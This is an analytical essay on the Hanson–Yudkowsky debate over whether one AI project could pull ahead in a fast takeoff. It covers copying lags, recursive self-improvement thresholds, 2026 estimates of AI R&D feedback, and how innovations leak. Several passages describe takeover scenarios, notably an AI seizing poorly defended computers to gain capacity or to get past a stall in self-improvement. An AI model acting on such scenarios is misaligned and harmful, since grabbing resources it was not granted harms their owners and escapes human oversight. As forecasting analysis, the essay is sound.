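Copying takes time, however, so a leader can keep an advantage even if everything eventually leaks. Suppose that every follower starts out the same size as the leader and takes the same path, but four months later. The leader's capacity compared with that of one follower is then:

ratio = 2<sup>lag/doubling time</sup>

The four-month lag is only an illustration. The table shows how much advantage it gives the leader at different speeds, first over one follower and then over a million followers combined, counting four months as 17 weeks.

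| Everyone's doubling time | Leader compared with one follower | Leader's share of the total with a million followers |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.26 times as large | About 1 in 800,000 |
| One month | 16 times as large | About 1 in 60,000 |
| One week | About 131,000 times as large | About 12% |

A four-month lead is a modest commercial advantage if capacity doubles every year, but if it doubles every week, the leader has more capacity than 100,000 followers combined, even though every improvement it makes reaches all of them within four months. This calculation is behind the idea that a lead of months could be decisive in a rapid takeoff.

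The number of followers matters as much as the leader's size relative to each one. A leader 16 times as large as each follower outweighs any 15 of them combined but is tiny compared with a million combined. For the leader to equal a million followers, they must lag by about 20 doubling times, which is 20 weeks if capacity doubles weekly and 20 years if it doubles yearly.

The swamping argument, that the team's AI would remain one among many, holds only if rivals copy that AI quickly relative to the speed of growth. Hanson is right that a faster shared takeoff gives the leader no extra advantage if the copying lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. That could happen if AIs do the copying, since faster growth would then speed up copying too. But part of the lag may depend on people who negotiate contracts, change jobs or build data centres at the usual human pace. If the lag stays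 at four months while growth speeds up, the leader can become dominant even though it keeps no secret for longer than that.

### Sixty doublings or twenty

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson considered a series of twenty deep insights, each of which would double the system's effectiveness and give the project just enough extra ability to find the next. He calculated that together they would improve the system by a factor of a million, which he said would be "nowhere near enough". Three days later, he estimated that a project would need about sixty doublings, or over twenty orders of magnitude, which is more than a hundred trillion times the improvement from the twenty insights.

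Hanson's assumption that the AI starts out far less capable than a person is questionable, however. His 2017 post counted the team together with its AI, and a team can do plenty while its AI is still useless. Ten people of average capacity in a world of ten billion have a billionth of the total. They would need about 30 relative doublings to reach half the total, which would still be difficult but is only half the number he had asked for.

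Yudkowsky's lower figure, two to six orders of magnitude, covered only the growth between the AI's critical point and nanotechnology. He also told Hanson that people waste most of the effort that could go into key scientific insights on red herrings, silly ideas and going to the bathroom. He thought correcting this would speed up the thinking part of science by at least three orders of magnitude. Hanson answered that a person can spot a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, just as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

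Six orders of magnitude are about 20 doublings, so the series of insights that Hanson dismissed as hopelessly inadequate would take an AI from its critical point to nanotechnology even at the top of Yudkowsky's range. Hanson was also measuring total capacity, while Yudkowsky was measuring how much the AI had to improve before it could build one extremely powerful technology. Hanson's larger number is the relevant one if an AI must match the world's output to take over, but a much smaller improvement might be enough if it needs only a technology that nobody can counter.

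Yudkowsky's route needs less growth, but it also assumes that the AI can build and use the technology before others can build it or defend themselves. He gave no derivation for his range of two to six orders of magnitude. Hanson pointed out that if this happened in a world of emulations, the AI would have to beat many more creatures, and stronger ones. An improvement large enough today might not be enough then.

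### Taking resources instead of growing them

The share and lag formulas assume that a project has to grow its own capacity, but it might be able to take other people's. In his additions to Hanson's list of factors, Yudkowsky noted that many actors can use a good design at the same time unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. Hanson's list includes a similar factor, "Grab It First", which gives an advantage to whoever first seizes a resource worth much more than what it takes to grab and defend it.

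Seizing capacity could greatly shorten the time a small project needs to reach half of the world's capacity. A project that starts with a millionth of the world's capacity and seizes a tenth of it gains almost 17 relative doublings at once, and then needs only about three more to reach half. If the project doubles monthly while the world doubles yearly, those remaining doublings take less than four months. Without the seizure, growing to half would take 22 months.

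A project might manage this with an AI that was mediocre at most things but good enough at breaking into computers and keeping others out. In his 2017 post, Hanson includes theft as a possible key task, but he requires the AI to be vastly better than everyone else at stealing resources while also preventing others from stealing from it. He compares this advantage to having the first atomic bomb and enough other resources to take over the world with it.

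Leakage limits this route as well. If a dozen projects learn to break into the same computers within a few weeks of one another, they have to compete for those computers, and defenders can use similar AIs to find and fix the vulnerabilities. An early thief would have to secure enough computing power to matter before rivals or defenders caught up.

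## Whether one project's improvements would feed on themselves

The calculations above take a project's growth rate as given. Yudkowsky expected that rate to be very high because an AI's improvements would make it better at finding further improvements. This feedback would give a small team control only if it were strong and ran inside the project. Feedback that passes through chip factories, paying customers and other people's research speeds up everyone involved.

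### Recursion and its threshold

In early December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several posts arguing about what "recursion" meant. Yudkowsky explained it with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and believes he has discovered compound interest. But his total earnings after *t* years have only gone from $100,000*t* to $100,500*t*, so they still grow linearly. They would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting the payments. To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky imagined giving the friend extra money and asked whether his later income would rise much.

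Yudkowsky applied the same test to Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster computers. He asked what would happen if they had to work on machines from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months, and he guessed that this would become 19 months with the older machines or 17 with the newer ones, because desktop speed wasn't what limited the research. He didn't work at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected.

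He then imagined the engineers, and the rest of the economy, running as software on the chips they make. The first doubling takes 18 months. Everyone now thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months by the calendar, and the one after that four and a half. If *y* is the time the engineers experience and *t* is calendar time, then in suitable units:

d*y*/d*t* = e<sup>*y*</sup>, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

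Here *C* is a constant that depends on the starting conditions, and *y* goes to infinity as *t* approaches *C*. With the doubling times above, that happens after 36 months. Yudkowsky knew that physics rules this out, and he said the scenario wasn't remotely realistic. He wanted to show that feedback can change the shape of a growth curve as well as its steepness.

Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with a nuclear reactor. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite under a Chicago stadium until *k* passed 1 at the 57th layer. The neutron intensity doubled every two minutes at a *k* of 1.0006, whereas the reaction would have died away at 0.9994. Yudkowsky suggested asking how many further improvements each improvement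 to an AI leads to on average. He admitted that the comparison was inexact, since neutrons split atoms the same way each time while an AI has to invent something new.

He concluded that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or explode. To grow at a pace people could follow, it would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect them. But he had no estimate of *k*, and he didn't think anyone could calculate the path of a hard takeoff. The reactor example shows that small differences near the threshold matter a great deal, but not which side of it an AI would be on.

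Yudkowsky suggested how an AI whose self-improvement had stalled might get past the stall. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors calculates that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power, by renting it or taking over badly defended machines. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the changes will take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to its code will run on far more hardware. He expected the largest jump to come when the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers.

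### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the 2008 exchange with a business plan with the same promise but no AI. UberTool, an imaginary company, has found a set of tools that each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions improving them together and to keep the main results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this had even a tiny chance of working. He accepted that tools sometimes improve one another in rapid bursts, but said that these usually run out quickly and that only three in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

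Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would use its own tools to build better tools. The closest real example he knew was Engelbart's team, whose tools never seemed to make it radically productive, even at building better tools. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed with a plan that sounds implausible for UberTool.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Engelbart's software helped people with the visible part of their work, such as cutting and pasting text, but good ideas come from processes in the brain that no software could access. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing is spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% is really 2%. The gain in people's ability to invent the next tool is probably smaller still. Yudkowsky compared this to a compiler, a program that translates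 code into a form a machine can run, that optimises its own code. It may become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't help it find another improvement.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Engelbart bought his chips from one company and his electricity from another. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, then making itself 50% more productive speeds up that progress by half a percent. "Your cascades can only go through what you do locally," he wrote. A project's own *k* is therefore roughly the strength of the whole loop multiplied by the share the project controls. He thought an AI could escape this limit by automating the thinking itself, and so taking over more and more of the work that outsiders had been doing.

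This explains Engelbart's failure well, but it sets a demanding standard for a small team. The team's AI would have to replace most of the outside labour the team depends on, possibly including the people who make its chips. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why chip factories might not be an obstacle. First, the AI might not need many chips. He suspected that a well-designed mind could match a human while running on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even a 1996 one, though he said there were "no real numbers behind it." Second, nanotechnology could let the AI make its own hardware and collect its own energy.

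Hanson thought the second route assumed an extreme degree of intelligence. A week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Nanotechnology would let the project's improvements feed on themselves, but an AI that can develop it alone is already far ahead of everyone else, so nanotechnology can't explain how the project first got ahead.

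### The hockey-stick objection

In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", Hanson compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to the sales forecasts of internet start-ups, which begin flat and then shoot upward. He imagined a firm that studies many models of demand for its product. Sales hardly grow in some models and the firm loses a million dollars, while in others sales explode and it makes billions. The firm concludes that it is a great investment even if there is only a 0.1% chance that one of the explosive models is right. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many models allow it. Sorting the possible AIs into those that stall and those that explode doesn't show how likely an explosion is.

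He also denied that feedback loops are unique to AI. A larger population produces more inventors. Cheaper transport creates larger markets, which support more specialised firms, including firms that improve transport. Economies are full of such loops, yet few things ever grow a thousandfold or keep accelerating for long. He told Yudkowsky that the basic reason is that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort.

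Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google did go through periods of sharply accelerating growth. He blamed many of the diminishing returns in human economies on poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, none of which would affect a single mind. That is a reasonable point about organisations, but returns also diminish because the easiest improvements are found first, and that would be true for a single mind too. As evidence against diminishing returns, Yudkowsky noted that human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, so evolution evidently didn't need a thousandfold increase to get from one to the other. Hanson thought that a factor of four was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. He seems right, since this is a single case, and the brain was designed by natural selection rather than by itself.

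Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how to measure a feedback loop. Hanson asked at what point a "fractional" influence of one kind of growth on another becomes a "tremendous" one, and complained that Yudkowsky could define this point only in extremely simple models. Economists now have a more general answer and some numbers to put into it.

### Estimates from present-day AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress in AI keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. The paper avoids using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and employs two of the paper's economists, explains that some people apply that term to any feedback, while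 others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous.

The central loop runs from algorithms to AI ability and back. Better algorithms let a company get a more capable model from the same computing power, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

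Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Below 1, growth slows unless somebody adds more people or chips. At 1, growth is exponential, and above 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

Every company might cross this threshold together, which wouldn't be a local takeoff. A project with a high but steady growth rate could also outgrow the world without crossing it.

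To estimate the first term, the paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so a given level of ability needs a third as much computing power as the year before. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on this index.

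The loop sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 15%. At that rate, a year's seven points would nearly triple research effort, which is roughly the increase needed to triple efficiency again.

The paper compares two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so seven points would multiply research effort by about 1.9 instead of nearly 3. Multiplying the three terms gives a loop strength of about 0.56, which means each trip around the loop returns a little over half of the gain that went in. On these figures, the loop speeds up progress but would fade without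 more inputs.

The result is sensitive to its inputs, however:

- The fourfold figure is a self-report about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.
- The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. If the entire fourfold gain came during the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold.
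- One estimate that the paper lists has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving everything else alone lowers the threshold to about 7%, and 9% is then enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again.

The paper's conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a reasonable guess, but a small error could overturn it. METR calls the calibration very loose and says a long, rapid acceleration remains possible.

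There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on AI each day in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts a similar change, from chatbots that produced short snippets of code to agents that write entire files. Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures show heavy use of AI in research, but they don't measure how much faster anyone discovers better algorithms.

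The idea of low-hanging fruit has also returned to the debate, now as a formal model. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They start from several researchers' complaint that agents contribute to frontier research but make only the easy gains. If the complaint is right, a burst of AI-made improvements could end once the easy ones are gone.

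METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a project in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain takes about 350 such steps, compounded, or 5,600 hours, which is less than three years of full-time work for one person. METR calls the estimate very uncertain. Six AI models that tried to improve the training further added little, but they started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so most of the easy improvements had been made.

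The speedrun gives both men some support. A modest amount of labour produced an enormous gain, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the gain came from dozens of separate improvements, as Hanson would expect. The model was small, so the results may not carry over to large ones.

### Whether the loop closes inside one project

A company's AI can improve its algorithms only as fast as it can test ideas, and tests use a lot of computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to final training runs. If AI researchers can't make much progress without more experiments, adding more researchers will soon stop helping. An attempt to measure how far research labour can replace experiments gave inconclusive results.

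Scale is a more serious problem for a small team. Another study that the paper cites found that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the gains thus seem to pay off only for those with huge amounts of hardware. The paper gives an extreme version, in which *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training computing power:

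ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until the project gets more computing power. A team with fixed hardware would stall, however good its AI became at designing algorithms. The real hardware constraint is probably less severe, but even a mild one favours the largest companies over a small team.

A large company has another loop available, in which a better model brings in more revenue to buy chips and data for the next one. According to the paper, this is self-evidently happening already, and a single firm's revenue can drive it without noticeably affecting the wider economy. The money ends up with one firm, but the loop is less local than that suggests, because it depends on customers, chipmakers and above all investors, who finance most of the spending. It also needs sites for data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at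 least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The same outside dependencies limited Engelbart on a far smaller scale, and the firm's own AI can do little to speed most of them up.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about Engelbart can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the AI industry's loop has a strength of 1.5, well above the threshold of 1, and the leading firm produces a third of the progress it uses. The firm's own loop then has a strength of about 0.5. The industry would accelerate without further inputs, but the leader would slow down if cut off from the other firms. To sustain the acceleration alone, the leader would have to produce more than two-thirds of the progress it uses. In this way, a strong industry-wide loop could produce the shared takeoff Hanson expected.

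All these estimates describe systems that need vast amounts of data and hardware. Yudkowsky's basement team was instead supposed to find a design that learns from little data on ordinary computers. The economists allow that an AI good only at narrow optimisation might happen to find algorithms that learn far more efficiently and keep learning while in use. Such a discovery could let improvements feed on themselves inside a much smaller project, and past measurements of today's methods wouldn't predict it.

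Yudkowsky's nightmare case in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" is a haphazardly built mind that starts out less intelligent than its programmers but much faster, then sets off an intelligence explosion once it comes to understand intelligence. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that researchers would use huge amounts of hardware to steadily improve a system that can't improve itself, perhaps as far as average human ability. He said this would count against his views to some degree. Progress so far has looked more like this second path, with ability rising quite smoothly as companies add computing power. He also predicted that researchers could not push such a system well past the smartest humans without setting off an explosion, which is harder to judge from the smooth progress so far.

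The path Yudkowsky wanted is slower in one respect, because a Friendly AI would sometimes have to put off an improvement until someone had verified that its goals would survive the change. He also expected the team's deeper insight to speed up progress, but he gave no reason to think that this gain would outweigh the delay. If it doesn't, the careful team's improvements compound more slowly than those of a careless rival with the same ideas.

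## Whether improvements would spread to rivals

However quickly an AI improves itself, its makers gain control of the future only if other projects can't copy the improvements. This matters more to a careful team, because a rival with the same ideas could skip verification and pull ahead. Yudkowsky expected most improvements to stay with the project that made them, mainly because of how minds store what they learn. Hanson expected them to spread, as innovations do in other industries.

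### Why AIs might be unable to trade what they learn

In December 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody writing a new AI program could buy its knowledge ready-made. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but not what another program had learned from them. Yudkowsky called this learned material "cognitive content" and thought each AI would have to produce its own.

Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that run the same source code and see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they effectively think in different languages. By looking at the same apple, they could work out which of their concepts match and slowly build a common vocabulary. AIs with different designs would find this much harder. He thought that any two of the many designs he had seen at AI conferences would need an immense amount of work just to exchange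 plain facts.

Yudkowsky thought that improvements to an AI's code would also be hard to transfer, because an AI can change its own code far more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI built differently. A new general algorithm might be worth selling, but only a few algorithms had ever come into wide use. An AI that could understand one and build it into itself would already be able to do AI theory, and Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff to begin at about that point. Trade in improvements would therefore start too late for rivals to share in the takeoff. He made an exception for AIs that share a design and whose makers build them to trade, and he doubted that the difficulty of translating between designs would slow superintelligences for long.

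Yudkowsky's argument that AIs would have trouble trading thoughts with each other is a good one, but people can also carry ideas between projects. A programmer can read a rival's paper or hire one of the rival's staff without having to translate its program. Yudkowsky's basement team depended on this kind of exchange, since it was supposed to combine its own insights with other scientists' published work. He also noted that cheap computing makes it easier for AIs to share data and each do their own learning. He meant this as a reason AIs wouldn't need to trade finished thoughts, but sharing data is also a way for rivals to catch up.

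### Hanson's case for shared standards

Hanson replied three days later in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He argued that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. As people find out what works, they settle on a few designs, and anyone who sticks with an odd standard tends to be marginalized. On this view, the variety Yudkowsky saw at conferences was a sign of a young field. Hanson said that academics cared more about writing papers than about making their systems compatible, but that commercial developers would try much harder to match standards and share code.

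Hanson's favourite example was Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to give a computer a huge store of common-sense knowledge. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical design would be enough for human-level intelligence. He thought a mind, like a cell or a developed economy, needs a great deal of good content as well as good structure. He therefore thought that people who start from scratch on their own rarely beat established groups that can pool their improvements.

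Hanson counted anything that helps a mind focus its attention well as content, not only facts such as the capital of France. When Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby learns from raw data, Hanson said that it does, but that its genes also tell it what sorts of patterns to expect, and that adults then direct its attention and tell it things. In "Wrapping Up" he defined content as a system's small modular features, and architecture as its most important and least modular ones.

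These definitions make Hanson's position hard to test. At Jane Street in 2011, he agreed that adding enough material to a head could make it vastly more powerful, but said he would call most of that material content, even if Yudkowsky called it architecture, because a million little pieces are more like content. On that basis, almost any large advantage could count as content. Whether a rival can catch up depends less on the label than on whether it can copy or replace the advantage piece by piece.

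Hanson compared a mind to New York. He predicted that few people would move to a new city in the desert with better roads and subways, because New York's value comes from all the people in it doing lots of specific things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function, so one team might have a working car while everyone else had only parts.

A team's lead also depends on how many insights matter. Hanson imagined a team that has thirty insights its rivals lack, while the rivals have thirty that the team lacks. All of these insights gradually leak, so the team's overall lead may be small. If only one insight matters, one team is more likely to have it alone for a while.

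Hanson and Yudkowsky's best evidence about AI itself was Eurisko, a program by Lenat that could modify itself. Both men respected it, but its growth slowed and then stopped. Lenat concluded that it needed more knowledge, so he built Cyc, and Hanson agreed with him. Yudkowsky objected that Lenat was still adding knowledge fifteen years later and that Cyc seemed to work less well than Eurisko. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be needed, and Yudkowsky replied that the idea was being "incrementally more and more falsified". Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because anyone can explain a failure by saying that the system needed more content.

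### The comparison with humans, farming and industry

Hanson's historical argument was that the people who start a faster kind of growth have gained a smaller advantage each time, from early humans to farming to industry. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 post, he suggested three causes:

- **Sharing information.** If groups can't learn from one another, a new ability spreads mainly when the group that has it displaces the others. Once they can learn from one another, more of them survive and benefit.
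- **Interdependence.** Western Europe industrialised as a unit, so Britain gained little relative to its neighbours, while the whole region gained much more relative to outsiders.
- **Generations per doubling.** Each new economy has had fewer generations in the time it takes to double. If a leader's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of that time, it has had fewer generations in which to multiply.

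Hanson acknowledged that the last cause would be sensitive to generation times. AI could greatly shorten these, since copying a program takes minutes while raising a child takes decades. He considered the other two more robust and expected only moderate inequality from the next transition.

One reader replied that farming and industrial methods are easy to reverse-engineer, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. This is a serious objection to the comparison, because neighbours can see a farmer's wheat growing, but outsiders may not know that an AI exists, let alone how it works.

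Yudkowsky's own comparison was with the rise of human intelligence, and he used chimpanzees as his example. They share about 95% of our DNA and have nearly all the same brain areas, though some are smaller. They also know things that most people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch. But chimpanzees don't outdo humans in any branch of science by knowing more about it. He concluded that a small change in architecture had let humans outcompete animals whose abilities had accumulated over millions of years.

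Hanson attributed the same outcome to culture. Language let people pass on what they learned, and their free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. He thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support and then brings very large ones, so a small difference between species could have had a huge effect. Yudkowsky replied that people had raised chimpanzees in human surroundings, and that one of them, Kanzi, learned a great deal but never became a scientist.

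The chimpanzee evidence fits both explanations, since humans would win under either. How local an intelligence explosion would be depends more on whether rival AI projects can learn from one another, as the regions of Europe did, or are as separate as humans and chimpanzees. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that AI projects looked like species, which share genes only among their own members. He said the projects rewrote their own code and used little of what other projects' systems had learned.

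In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that although knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the leading nation doesn't get ever further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already discovered. By contrast, our ancestors kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. By this point, Yudkowsky and Hanson largely agreed that copying determines whether self-reinforcing growth is shared.

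Yudkowsky and Hanson never agreed on which comparison suits AI. Yudkowsky complained that people were playing "reference class tennis", in which everyone has a favourite analogy and refuses to give it up. Hanson answered in 2013 that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He saw the three transitions as useful but weak evidence, and he trusted concepts from the study of economic growth more than newly invented ones. He is right that the evidence is weak, because three cases can show that sharing has increased but not that it will keep increasing for a technology that its owner can run in private.

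### Trade secrets and the NSA

At Jane Street, Hanson said that companies in every industry try to keep secrets and fail. Yudkowsky thought they could succeed if they spent a bit more money. When Hanson asked why they don't, Yudkowsky replied, "The NSA actually does, and they succeed," referring to the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency.

Later leaks have weakened this example. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of NSA documents. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and within weeks other attackers had used one of them to spread the WannaCry ransomware. But the NSA had reportedly used that tool for about five years before it leaked. Five years of secrecy could easily keep improvements from rivals during a takeoff of a few weeks, though not over a century of industrial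 growth.

Hanson's better example was Silicon Valley. A software company that sets up there knows that employees will leave and take its secrets with them, but accepts this because it also learns from other companies' former employees. Companies make a similar trade when they send staff to conferences. Hanson argued that companies deliberately choose places and policies that lead to leaks because they expect to gain more from others' leaks than they lose from their own.

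Yudkowsky called this "a lesser form of publication". He said research was either published or proprietary, and he knew of no group of firms that traded innovations with one another but withheld them from everyone else. He asked the audience to correct him if, for example, three leading trading firms did this. Such a group could punish a member that took ideas without offering any in return. Without one, a project can use everyone else's published work and give nothing back. Yudkowsky told the audience that the Singularity Institute planned to do this by keeping its most important insights private and hoping that everyone else released theirs.

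That plan weakens Hanson's claim that loners lose to groups that share, because a team that reads everything and publishes nothing has the whole field's public knowledge as well as its own. But it gets no outside help with its private work. Hanson's example was programming languages, since one with many users also has many people who can improve it. When Yudkowsky guessed that Jane Street used a proprietary language of its own, someone in the audience said it was merely esoteric, and Hanson replied that a specialised tool has advantages but fewer people to improve it.

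Hanson also thought that in a total war, a country should keep a technology to itself or its allies if the technology has strong military uses and few others. But he thought people were too tempted to reason this way in peacetime, when a country usually gains more by sharing its technology so that the whole world can develop it. If governments came to see advanced AI as mainly a military technology, Hanson's exception for military technology would apply, and he would have less reason to expect sharing.

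### AlphaGo Zero

In 2011, Hanson said that recent AI successes came mostly from combining many small contributions, and he cited Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. The argument revived after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. This program worked very differently. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, wrote that it had a single neural network and no handcrafted features, learned nothing from human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself.

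Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson on two points. It played better Go without using any of the knowledge people had accumulated over centuries, and DeepMind had got far ahead without an economy of specialised firms to supply the parts. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build the same program, it was because Google had special chips that weren't generally available, DeepMind's staff were unusually good at using existing ideas, or both. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. This happened without self-improvement, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

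Yudkowsky expected Hanson to reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, while the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI would struggle to learn. He pointed out that people had also needed centuries to learn Go. He wanted the new assumption about real-world facts written down, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

Hanson replied that he had never said no one would find another simple, powerful tool. Computers had long had superhuman ways to sort lists and fit lines to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more tool of this kind. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and that managing this complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was anywhere close to the last tool needed for a mind as broad as the world economy. He accepted that a small team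 can keep an important innovation secret, but said that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations.

AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky on architecture, because its simpler design beat a more complicated one that had learned from human experts. The support is limited, since a program can play unlimited games of Go and get a clear result from each, but nobody can practise running a company or designing a drug that way.

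The program is weaker evidence that improvements stay local. One of the existing ideas Yudkowsky mentioned was the residual network, a way of building very deep neural networks that Microsoft researchers had published in 2015. DeepMind published its own method in October 2017. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, a free program based on that method, which had won all of its games against a group of top professionals. Facebook needed about 2,000 graphics processors to train it. Google's chips and DeepMind's expertise did not keep a large rival out for long, although a small one could hardly have afforded the hardware.

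### How language models copy one another

Language models are a more direct test of Yudkowsky's claim that AIs can't exchange what they learn. In 2008 he said that programmers couldn't buy preprocessed content to plug into a new system. Programmers now routinely download models pretrained on vast amounts of text and adapt them. Developers also train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation.

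In March 2023, Stanford researchers used both methods to make a chatbot called Alpaca. For less than $600, they trained a Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. They didn't need to translate one model's internal concepts into the other's, because both models used ordinary text. The barrier between designs still exists, but developers can get around it much more cheaply than Yudkowsky expected. However, a small model made by distillation, such as Alpaca, picks up the original's style more easily than its knowledge, and outsiders can't train on the outputs of a model that a company hasn't released.

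Hanson was right that AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge. He was also right that developers would converge on common designs, since nearly all the leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer. In 2011 he said that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, which describes much of what followed. But the models got their knowledge from the internet with a fairly simple learning method, rather than from a hand-built store like Cyc, and this is much closer to what Yudkowsky had described at Jane Street.

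Yudkowsky later said that reality had gone even further in his direction than he had argued in the debate. He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs to generalise, and by how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. He may be right about intelligence, but this doesn't help his case for a local takeoff. A simple design is easy to describe in a paper, or for an employee to remember when changing jobs, and other companies can buy computing power and train on the same internet text.

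### What a lag of six months is worth

Facebook's Go program came out 28 weeks after DeepMind published its method. The lag formula from earlier, 2<sup>lag/doubling time</sup>, gives the leader's advantage over one follower of equal size. If capacity doubles every year, a 28-week lag makes the leader about 1.45 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is nearly 90 times as capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 270 million times as capable, and so more capable than a million followers combined.

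The Go example shows only what an ordinary copying delay could mean during very fast growth, since Go programs are not the world economy. An estimate of 28 weeks is probably too short for a secret system, because Facebook could read DeepMind's paper and DeepMind had the program before the paper came out. It may be too long if AIs do the copying, since they could work faster than Facebook's engineers.

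OpenAI has since been less open than DeepMind was. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, so outsiders had little chance to study it for seven months. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Other companies still had comparable models about a year after the release. By the same formula, a developer with a year's lead would have only twice its rivals' capacity if capacity doubles yearly, but about 4,000 times their capacity if it doubles monthly.

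Leaks are especially dangerous for a small team. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A basement team could not afford that, so its design would have to need far less computing power, as Yudkowsky hoped. If the design needs hardware on that scale, the team has to find investors and suppliers, and some of them will want details of the design. A large company that learns the idea can run it on far more chips, and might overtake the team as soon as it copies the design, even if it started months later.

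## What competition among many AIs does to the goals they start with

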